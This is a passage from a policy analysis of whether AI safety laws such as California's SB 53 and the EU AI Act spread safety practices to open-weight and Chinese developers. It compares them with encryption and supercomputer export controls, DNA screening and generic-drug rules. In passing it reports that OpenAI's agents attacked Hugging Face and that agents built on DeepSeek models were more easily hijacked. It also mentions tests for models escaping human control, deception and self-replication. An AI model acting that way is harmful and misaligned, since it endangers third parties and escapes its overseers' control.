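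Researchers also agree more about the problem than about how to solve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a shared research agenda, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. It calls for more work on protections inside the model itself, because open-weight developers cannot rely on the safeguards that closed developers have added. So an open-weight developer that copied all of the leading developers' practices would still lack some of the protections it needs.

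### What Chinese law asks for

Chinese developers must comply with many AI regulations at home, most of which address other dangers. National rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their algorithms, assess security before deployment, label AI-generated content and make models refuse certain requests. Depending on the breach, penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. Formally voluntary standards also matter, because regulators consult them when judging whether a company has met the binding rules.

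The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or recommended national standard in China that explicitly covers frontier risks such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. Graham Webster of Stanford, whom The Next Web cites, says China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A model trained to meet them can refuse political questions and still help with a cyberattack.

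The government has signalled that this may change. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document, calls for regular safety evaluations, including tests of whether a model might escape human control. It also mentions the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A draft standard in Shanghai lists similar dangers, including deception and self-replication, but the section on what developers should evaluate deals with hacking. Neither document is binding, but Chinese companies often prepare for draft rules before they take effect, so a draft could still influence what they test.

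These documents also don't amount to a policy against open weights. President Xi Jinping has endorsed open-weight models while stressing human control over AI, according to The Next Web. The American government has not filled the gap either. Its voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risks reportedly covers certain closed models but not open ones.

The institute's panel concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment. Z.ai deferred to government guidance on the most extreme risks, an approach the panel called "complete passivity". If that description is accurate, a change in China's rules would probably alter these companies' behaviour faster than any rule from California. A Chinese company without an American-style voluntary framework may still take safety measures. The institute says it isn't obvious whether a company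 is more likely to keep its own promises or to follow a government's draft standard.

### Telling the causes apart

Several explanations fit Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3. The decision came 12 days after the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, and 24 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic had already restricted their own hacking models, and the Shanghai draft had singled out hacking for evaluation. GLM-5.3 was also much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which might have worried Z.ai even without a rule or example to follow.

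The first Shanghai report appeared about two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the enacted law cannot have caused it, although the EU AI Act was already law and California was debating the bill. The Seoul and Chinese commitments came before the report.

SB 53 took effect between two editions of the safety index, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. From December 2025 to July 2026, Z.ai's overall grade fell from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D- and Meta rose from D to D+. The index also grades information sharing, which is closer to what SB 53 requires. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the five lower-ranked companies had grades between C and D- in that category. In July the same five were between D+ and D-.

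Those grades don't support the idea that followers caught up with the leaders' practices in the law's first months. They also aren't good evidence that the followers got worse, because OpenAI and xAI, which the law is much more likely to cover, received lower overall grades in July too. The panel may have become stricter, or expected more of every company as models became more dangerous. Six months is also a short time for a norm to spread overseas.

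Mistral should be the best test of whether the EU's rules change an open-weight developer's behaviour, since it is based in France and signed the Code of Practice. The panel ranked it last of the nine companies in July. But the panel stopped collecting evidence two months before enforcement began, and the Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so Mistral may have believed the chapter didn't apply to its models. Mistral was more careful with Large 4, after enforcement had begun, but that model was also more capable, so the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason.

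A better comparison would track two groups of open-weight developers, one that sells widely in the EU and one that does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups followed 2 of 10 safety practices before enforcement, and that a year later the first group followed 6 and the second followed 5. The first group added four practices, but the second added three without the same exposure to the law. The estimated effect of exposure to the EU's rules would therefore be only one extra practice.

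Even this could be misleading. If the second group improved because it copied the first, the law caused some of that improvement too, and defenders of the laws predict this kind of indirect influence. Researchers would need evidence of where a practice came from.

One possible way to identify where a practice came from is to look for details that only one law requires. SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers and publish a justification when they materially change their framework. The Chinese rules the institute describes contain nothing comparable. If DeepSeek or Moonshot began doing both, a likely explanation would be that they were imitating California or the companies it regulates. More labelling of AI-generated content would instead suggest Beijing's influence. By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblower policies, so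 there was no public sign of the practice at the Chinese developers or Mistral.

Researchers could test this properly with Illinois's audit requirement, because it doesn't begin until 2028. They could record now which followers commission audits, what the audits cover and why each company says it commissions them. If followers the law doesn't cover then start to buy the kind of audit Illinois prescribes, soon after the leaders do and without a new rule at home, that would be much stronger evidence that the practices required of leaders had spread.

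## Whether one-sided duties push users to unregulated models

Some critics argue that the laws are worse than futile because duties on the leading developers drive customers, researchers and investors towards developers without such duties. A duty that raises a leading developer's costs or makes its product less useful would lead to higher prices, more refusals or later releases, and some customers would then switch to an open-weight model. Formal models of partial regulation show how this could happen but cannot establish how large the effect is in practice. The available figures suggest that SB 53's paperwork costs too little to make many customers switch. Refusals and sudden losses of access could drive more of them away, but SB 53 requires neither.

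### What compliance costs

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the bill would cost the Department of Justice about $2 million a year, mostly for eight staff, but gave no figure for developers' costs. It covered an earlier version of the bill that still required audits.

Estimates for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 give a rough idea of what developers might spend on compliance. According to Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the department expected the quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Trade groups called this far too low. Rinehart asked three AI models to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, though he calls such figures "heroic". The highest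 estimate he cites came from the head of a payments company, who thought each developer might spend up to $815,500 a year.

Even that cost would be only 0.16% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, or 1.6% if the true cost were ten times as high. Fines would add little for a company that mostly complies, because SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million on a $100 million training run.

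The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of internal and external evaluations, documentation and quality management for models of different sizes.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
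| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These percentages are probably too low. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as investment, although a developer can use the same chips for its next model. It also favoured stricter rules. It estimated the cost of complying with a draft article from the European Parliament, which it considered the most demanding version then under negotiation, rather than the Code of Practice that developers follow today. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, up to 17% of development costs, for some AI systems and models. A share that large must come from small projects, because the highest amount the paper cites, €400,000, is less than 0.2% of the investment in a model at the EU's threshold.

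None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, which could be far larger than the cost of writing reports. A law that required security standards like those OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack would cost much more than SB 53 does now.

### From higher costs to lost customers

If the company with $500 million in revenue passed all $815,500 in compliance costs on to its customers, its prices would rise by about 0.16%. If each 1% price increase reduced its sales by 5%, an invented figure that assumes customers are very sensitive to price, it would lose about 0.8% of its sales. A company with $20 billion in revenue and the same compliance costs would lose about 0.02%.

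Customers of the leading developers have so far tolerated much more than that. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that businesses kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. The valuation might have been higher without the law, but there is no sign of investors leaving. SB 53 also gives researchers little reason to leave California, since its wording covers developers based elsewhere too.

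Refusals are a more plausible reason to switch, and they led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. But SB 53 does not specify which requests developers must refuse, and no legal duty is known to have caused those refusals.

A customer may also switch because a model becomes unavailable. The US government's order in June took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. A business that depended on either has good reason to keep an open-weight model ready, whatever it thinks of safety laws. In Europe, critics of the AI Act complain that it delays access to the newest models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If a closed developer postpones a European release because of the Act, some of its customers may switch to an open-weight model in the meantime and stay with it.

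### How far users have moved

Use of Chinese open-weight models has grown rapidly. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Between March 2025 and March 2026, total downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, while those of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million.

Much of this growth has little to do with closed models. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which cannot replace a leading closed model for difficult work. Automated software tests also download the same small models repeatedly, while a large company that copies a model to its own servers may add only one download to the count.

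Some users moved from one open-weight model to another. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Among the most-used open models there, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero in the last 12 of those months. A developer who replaced Meta's Llama with DeepSeek was already using an open-weight model.

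Figures that include closed models are more relevant. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a study in which Chinese open-weight models went from 1.2% of all OpenRouter tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in peak weeks of 2025. By April 2026, Chinese developers had more than 45%, although this figure may include some closed models. Closed models therefore lost share on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change models faster than a bank with an OpenAI contract.

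Scientists have also shifted toward open-weight models, though unevenly. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) identified 157,446 research papers that used language models. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when 44.0% used an open-weight family. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with a lead or senior author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the others to use non-Chinese open-weight models, so a general preference for openness does not explain the difference.

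### What happened before the duties applied

Most of the change in market share came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Chinese models had made all of their gain among open models on OpenRouter by then. Across all models, about two-thirds of the rise to April 2026 had happened by the 2025 peaks. Many of the scientists in Dunivin's 2026 papers must also have chosen their models before the law applied, because research takes months to publish.

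The timing is less clear for the EU, whose duties began on 2 August 2025. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads a few days earlier, but led by only 23 million. By March 2026 the lead was 428 million, so about 95% of it appeared after the duties began. The Act could have contributed to that, but a simpler explanation is that Alibaba's Qwen models were already popular and Alibaba kept releasing popular ones. From May 2025, Qwen models were the basis for at least 40% of new adapted models. In February 2026, when Qwen3.5 came out, people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice as often as those of the next eight major developers combined.

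### Why people choose open models

The Manhattan Institute thinks Chinese models win mainly on price. Any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, so competition among hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI pushes the price close to the cost of computing. Chinese developers also attach fewer conditions to the use of their models. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones. American companies also publish open models irregularly, which makes it hard for customers to plan around them.

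Other supporters of open weights emphasise control, including a business's ability to keep its data on its own machines. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

These explanations come mostly from advocates, and Dunivin could not separate the effect of price from those of performance, language or access. But cheap hosting, permissive licences and local control would attract users even if no government regulated the leading developers. Safeguards can also win customers. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 test by CAISI in which AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models. A hospital might pay extra to reduce that risk.

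### Who would gain from the rules

In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July 2026, technology companies urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The letter argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and help defenders find security flaws, and warned that "premature restrictions on open models" could drive innovation abroad. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories by 2 August. The letter does not mention SB 53 or any other existing law, so it is weak evidence that disclosure duties drive anyone away.

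Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Hindustan Times points out that Nvidia sells more chips if many small companies run their own models, and that Meta's open models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI also signed, although it has accused DeepSeek of the kind of distillation the letter defends as a common technique.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. According to The Next Web, Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that builds open models, found the missing names "far more interesting" than the signatures. Amodei replied in an Anthropic post that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American developers from competition but would not stop criminals. He wants tighter controls on chip exports,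 action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wider access always helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology.

Whatever Amodei's motives, his proposals would help his company, because chip controls and limits on distillation would slow its cheapest competitors. The White House adviser David Sacks suspects this kind of regulatory capture. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of these companies' safety concerns are "very genuinely held". But he thinks they also fear cheaper rivals because they "don't have huge moats", and he warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". He wants governments to write the rules, and gives the EU AI Act as an example.

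SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture because it exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. A law that required testing of every capable model would apply to many more of the leading developers' competitors. Large companies also disagree about which rules they want. Axios reports that in Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill with independent tests every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI backed a version without them.

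### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The leading American developers have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against threats such as the theft or distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving this protection only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

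The proposal addresses price and irregular releases, which are more likely than SB 53 to have caused the shift. It would also add a test for smaller models that SB 53 does not require. But the published models would be no easier to monitor or recall than Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute itself calls the target narrow, since each model would have to outperform its Chinese rivals, be safe enough to publish and not endanger the developer's trade secrets. Von Thun's warning about a cartel also applies, because the exemption would let the largest companies coordinate with less fear of competition law.

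### The burden on open developers

Other critics worry about the opposite effect, that rules written for large companies will drive out open developers and push users towards the leading companies. The newsletter AI Central argues that only large firms can afford audits, legal teams and evaluators who work inside the company, and that open developers have no central organisation for an evaluator to join. That may be true of volunteer projects, but Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai are companies with offices and staff. SB 53 also doesn't require audits or evaluators inside the company.

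The EU's rules are more of a concern because they have no revenue threshold for systemic-risk duties. If compliance cost The Future Society's figure of €1 million, a developer with €50 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on complying. The think tank interface says the drafters of the Code of Practice meant its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, while the EU's compute threshold would capture about 33 models. Several of those models could belong to one company, but the threshold may still catch developers that the drafters did not intend to cover. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage judged that draft's heaviest requirements mostly feasible for big companies, but that does not mean small ones could meet them.

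### How to detect an effect

Comparing customers in California with customers elsewhere would reveal little about SB 53's effects. The law applies to the developer, which sells much the same product in Texas or Japan, so any extra cost reaches all its customers. Researchers could compare companies just above the law's thresholds with companies just below them, but so few companies are near the thresholds that one popular new model could distort the result.

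Lambert and Brand grouped models by the developer's home region, and Dunivin grouped papers by their authors' links to China. Neither study tried to measure the effect of regulation. Chinese and American researchers speak different languages, face different prices and have different professional networks, so the gap between them cannot show what safety laws did.

Late releases in the EU would allow a better test. Suppose a closed model reaches Britain three months before the EU, and 20% of businesses in both places use open-weight models at the start. If that share rises to 24% in Britain and 27% in the EU over those three months, the delay may account for three percentage points of the EU's increase. Researchers would still have to show that the AI Act caused the delay, since developers also postpone European releases because of privacy and competition law.

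The June shutdown of Fable and Mythos could serve as a test of access limits. OpenRouter's records could show how many of the two models' users switched to open-weight models during those weeks, how many chose another closed model, and how many returned when Anthropic restored access.

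## Earlier rules on leading producers of spreading technologies

Nobody will have good data on SB 53's effects for years, but some older rules on a technology's leading producers have been around long enough to judge. The five American cases below differ in many ways, so each account covers the same points: whom the rule bound, how soon producers outside it caught up, what the rule produced, and what remained after they caught up. The rules on encryption and powerful computers limited access, while those on genetic engineering, made-to-order DNA and new drugs mainly produced information or norms.

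### Encryption and the foreign-availability test

Encryption scrambles data so that only people with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US export rules classed most encryption software with weapons, so an American company needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad but not at home. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, describes these controls as a way to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world.

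An encryption product's strength depends largely on the length of its key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992 the U.S. government readily let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion values. In 1995 a French computer scientist broke a message protected by such a key in about eight days, using spare time on ordinary workstations. Americans could buy software with 128-bit keys, which no computer could break by trying every value.

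Foreign programmers had little catching up to do, because the mathematics of encryption was already public. An American programmer released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Officials, trying to control the software but not the ideas, ruled in 1994 that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that exporting the same programs on a diskette required a licence. In 1997, PGP's supporters used this rule to export a new version by printing its code in books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages back into computers.

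Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the US government was normally supposed to drop a licence requirement if the countries it was worried about could get comparable products elsewhere in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The president could override this foreign-availability test on national security grounds. The separate law on arms exports, which covered encryption until 1996, had no such test. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the ordinary export rules that year, he exempted it from the test, saying that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed.

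A determined spy could get strong encryption anywhere, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or email program, and those programs were usually American. Similarly, safeguards on a popular closed AI model can still matter after an open-weight equivalent appears.

The limit also weakened people's defences. The National Research Council wanted the government to encourage widespread use of encryption because businesses and individuals needed it to protect their information. The council also found that the controls were damaging the American IT industry, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. In January 2000 the government began allowing companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

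The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products, although outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence gathering this preserved. They also left a security hole, because many companies never removed the weak export versions they had built into their software. Researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys, which companies had not needed for 15 years.

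Encryption is a poor comparison for training an AI model. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but a developer trying to match a leading model needs expensive hardware. The comparison is better for published weights, which are as easy to copy across a border as an encryption program.

### Export thresholds for powerful computers

The US government also restricted exports of high-performance computers, which other countries could use to develop nuclear weapons. Sellers needed a licence to export any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, describes a system that sorted countries into four tiers from January 1996. The third tier included Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

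The table shows some of the thresholds for that tier. Until 2000 the government set lower thresholds for military buyers, so the first two figures are for civilian buyers.

| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.3 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

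The threshold rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Most of the increase came in the last 17 months, when the threshold rose almost sevenfold. In February 2006 the president set a new threshold and changed the formula for measuring speed, so later figures are not comparable with these.

Ordinary computers were catching up with the controlled ones. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the Bush administration justified the 2002 increase by predicting that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. It also argued that countries could connect many small computers into a cluster that rivalled a supercomputer. Clusters made a limit on individual machines much less useful, because a country that could not buy one fast computer could buy a hundred slower ones without a licence. Thresholds for AI training compute have a similar weakness.

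Availability was supposed to be only one factor in the decision to raise the threshold. A 1997 law required the president to report to Congress beforehand on three things: whether such computers were available from foreign countries, what military uses they could have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the president's July 1999 report covered only two of the three. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the justification for the latest increase again focused on availability, and judged it inadequate.

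The evidence for the 1996 changes had been even weaker. The government relied heavily on a Stanford University study of foreign availability, in which GAO found two significant limitations. When the government relaxed the controls, it had not yet identified how countries such as India and Pakistan could use the computers for military purposes. GAO reported that the Department of Energy did not finish its study of nuclear weapons uses until June 1998, more than two years later, and that the Defense Department's study was still unfinished that September.

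AI developers that use marginal-risk clauses face the same temptation. Showing that a rival offers something similar is much easier than working out what harm would follow from relaxing a safeguard. The president at least had to answer all three questions, and auditors outside the administration checked his answers, whereas most of the AI clauses provide no outside check.

After the 1996 changes to the controls, exporters had to decide for themselves whether a sale needed a licence, which was difficult in countries like China where military and civilian buyers were hard to tell apart. Several unlicensed computers reached China and Russia, including 17 that GAO reported had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Manufacturers also had to keep records of who was using every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but the information they reported to the government was incomplete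 and unreliable.

Once ordinary computers had caught up with older restricted models, few limits on those models remained. Licensing continued for faster computers. A computer rated at 100,000 MTOPS needed a licence in 2001 but not after the threshold rose in 2002, so the rule delayed access to each level of capability without preventing anyone from eventually reaching it.

Controlling these computers should have been easier than controlling AI models. They were large physical machines made by relatively few companies, and buyers often needed parts and service. Someone who wanted a second computer had to buy it, whereas someone with a model's weights can copy them for free.

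### The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into living cells, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create dangerous microbes. They voluntarily paused certain experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume safely. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on their conclusions.

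The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, such as restricted laboratories, and a level of biological containment, such as weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They applied to NIH's own laboratories and to those it funded. NIH (1976) said it expected other laboratories in the United States and abroad to adopt them too.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson persuaded President Ford to set up a committee to replace each department's separate approach with a single set of guidelines. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that the committee's member agencies agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded.

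From the start, the rule did not cover private companies. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, was founded two months before NIH issued the guidelines, and it had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged Ford to find ways to make everyone follow the guidelines. Bills to extend them to industry never became law, but many companies voluntarily complied with the guidelines.

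The companies had several reasons to follow the guidelines. Their scientists often came from universities that already followed them, and Congress might have passed a stricter law if the companies had refused. Some cities and states also imposed rules. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, required every laboratory in the city to follow the guidelines, whoever paid for its research. This makes it hard to tell how much of the compliance was voluntary.

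The guidelines are still in force. NIH relaxed them in stages from the late 1970s, as scientists learned that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared, and renamed them in 2013 to include synthetic DNA explicitly. They call for research institutions to have biosafety committees to review this work. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of the first guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves effectively.

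The case is good evidence that a practice can spread well beyond the organisations required to follow it, but weak evidence that the practice prevented harm. The accidents people feared did not happen even after NIH relaxed its rules, so the experiments may have been safe enough without the rules.

It also differs from AI in who bears the risk. A microbe that escapes from a laboratory endangers its workers and neighbours first, so a company has a selfish reason to contain it, whereas a developer that publishes weights mostly exposes strangers to misuse. NIH could also withhold money from the leading laboratories, while the leading AI developers depend mainly on private investors and customers. The researchers worked in a small field where many knew each other, unlike AI developers in Beijing and San Francisco.

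### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist can send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the physical DNA by post. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening limits access to DNA, but it began as a norm among leading firms.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) identifies Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, as one of the first companies to screen DNA orders. It tested new screening software after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to have a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, which showed that many suppliers were not checking orders properly. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to agree on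 common practices and to head off rules they considered ill-conceived. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Competition nearly lowered the standard for screening DNA orders in 2009. A group founded by German firms had drafted a code that required human experts to examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster, cheaper but less thorough alternative, an automatic check against a fixed list. Critics objected that it was weaker than many firms' existing practice, and the two companies withdrew it by September, although no law prohibited it. In November both helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required human review.

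#### Market share and gaps

The consortium now has 36 members, which together have about 80% of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Yet *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it.

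Both figures are useful, but for different purposes. If most DNA comes from companies that screen, those companies can catch careless customers and make malicious ones work harder. But a criminal can seek out suppliers that don't screen, and may succeed even if those suppliers hold only 1% of the market. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) therefore sets its 2030 goal as a share of companies, aiming for more than 80% of them to screen both orders and customers.

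Zakaria and colleagues explain that non-members also gain from not screening, because they can charge less and deliver faster while the responsible firms pay for protection that benefits everyone. Some providers have never been asked to screen. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers, largely because few of those countries had clear rules. Members' screening can fail too. When outside researchers placed test orders in the name of a fictitious organisation, nearly all the providers they tried, including most of the consortium members, shipped material that proper checks should have stopped.

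#### From voluntary norm to law

The American government took much longer to act than the firms had. In December 2006 its biosecurity advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that followed them. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 instead. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for voluntary guidance because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology changes. By 2015 a research institute had found that voluntary compliance was widespread.

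In April 2024 the White House made federal research money conditional on buying synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement will take full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

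Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use software verified by a federal standards agency to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

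Private laboratories that take no federal money can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules. Neither it nor a House bill with the same general aim had passed by mid-November. Leading American DNA manufacturers support legislation, as do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who signed an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA manufacturers that already screen orders have a commercial reason to want their competitors to do the same.

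Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the rules elsewhere. The EU is considering mandatory screening with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue, and they expect it to adopt the law in 2027. Britain's guidance is voluntary, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled. China has no national screening policy, although ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that it has about 34% of the world's providers. Some large Chinese companies, including BGI, have joined the consortium anyway. The United States accounts for 30% to 40% of global purchases, so Mehta and Hopkins think its rules could influence about half of global orders if foreign suppliers want to keep selling there.

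Several things the leading firms developed have lasted. The consortium maintains a shared database of dangerous sequences, other organisations offer free screening software, and there has been an international standard since 2024, so a new supplier can start screening for much less than it cost the first ones. The eight-year record-keeping period in the 2026 policy also matches the consortium's original protocol. This match does not prove that the government copied the firms, because the 2010 guidance based the same period on the time limit for prosecuting a related crime.

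Ordering DNA is more like using a closed AI model than downloading an open-weight one, because the supplier sees every order and can refuse new ones from a customer it has already supplied. The closest equivalent to open weights is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Under the new policy, these machines may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. But the requirement covers only new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

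### Drug trials and generic copies

Drug approval is the clearest example of followers relying on information that a leader had to produce. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works, not only that it is safe. This usually requires large clinical trials. Until 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug approved under those rules often had to produce its own evidence, even though the original maker had already done the trials.

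The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act, created a shorter route to approval for generic drugs. A generic maker can rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original drug is safe and effective. It must normally show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that the body absorbs it in much the same way.

The usual test of absorption compares the amount of drug in volunteers' blood after they take each version. The FDA generally looks for a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between 80% and 125% for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's. A generic whose interval runs from 91% to 104% passes, but one whose interval runs from 78% to 121% fails because the true ratio could plausibly be below 80%. This kind of study may need only a few dozen volunteers, compared with hundreds or thousands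 for the original trials.

Congress also had to make sure companies would still pay for the first trials. The act lets them recover some of the patent time they lose during testing and approval. It also normally bars generic makers from applying to copy a drug with a new active ingredient until five years after its approval. With patents, the first maker often has the market to itself for more than a decade. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, and nearly all of those generics rely on the original trial results.

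Defenders of AI disclosure hope for this kind of lasting benefit. Strict rules can also create expertise. Mehta and Hopkins credit the FDA's standards with creating early demand for independent drug-testing services, which gave American testing firms a lasting advantage abroad.

Drug approval offers no evidence of what happens when followers are exempt from the rules, because the FDA also regulates generic makers. They need approval before selling a drug, must meet manufacturing standards and must report serious side effects. An open-weight developer below SB 53's threshold has no equivalent duties.

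The information also transfers between drugs because two pills with the same active ingredient and absorption should have the same effects, so doctors can use one company's trials to judge the other's product. But two AI models with the same benchmark score can behave very differently, as Kimi K3's failures at building browser attacks showed, so a leading developer's tests cannot establish that a follower's model is safe. A follower would need an equivalent of the absorption test to rely on a leader's safety results, but no such test exists.

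### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Whom the rule bound | When others had the technology | What remained | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Exporters from the United States | Already, in published form | Weak keys in old software | A follower could write the software cheaply |
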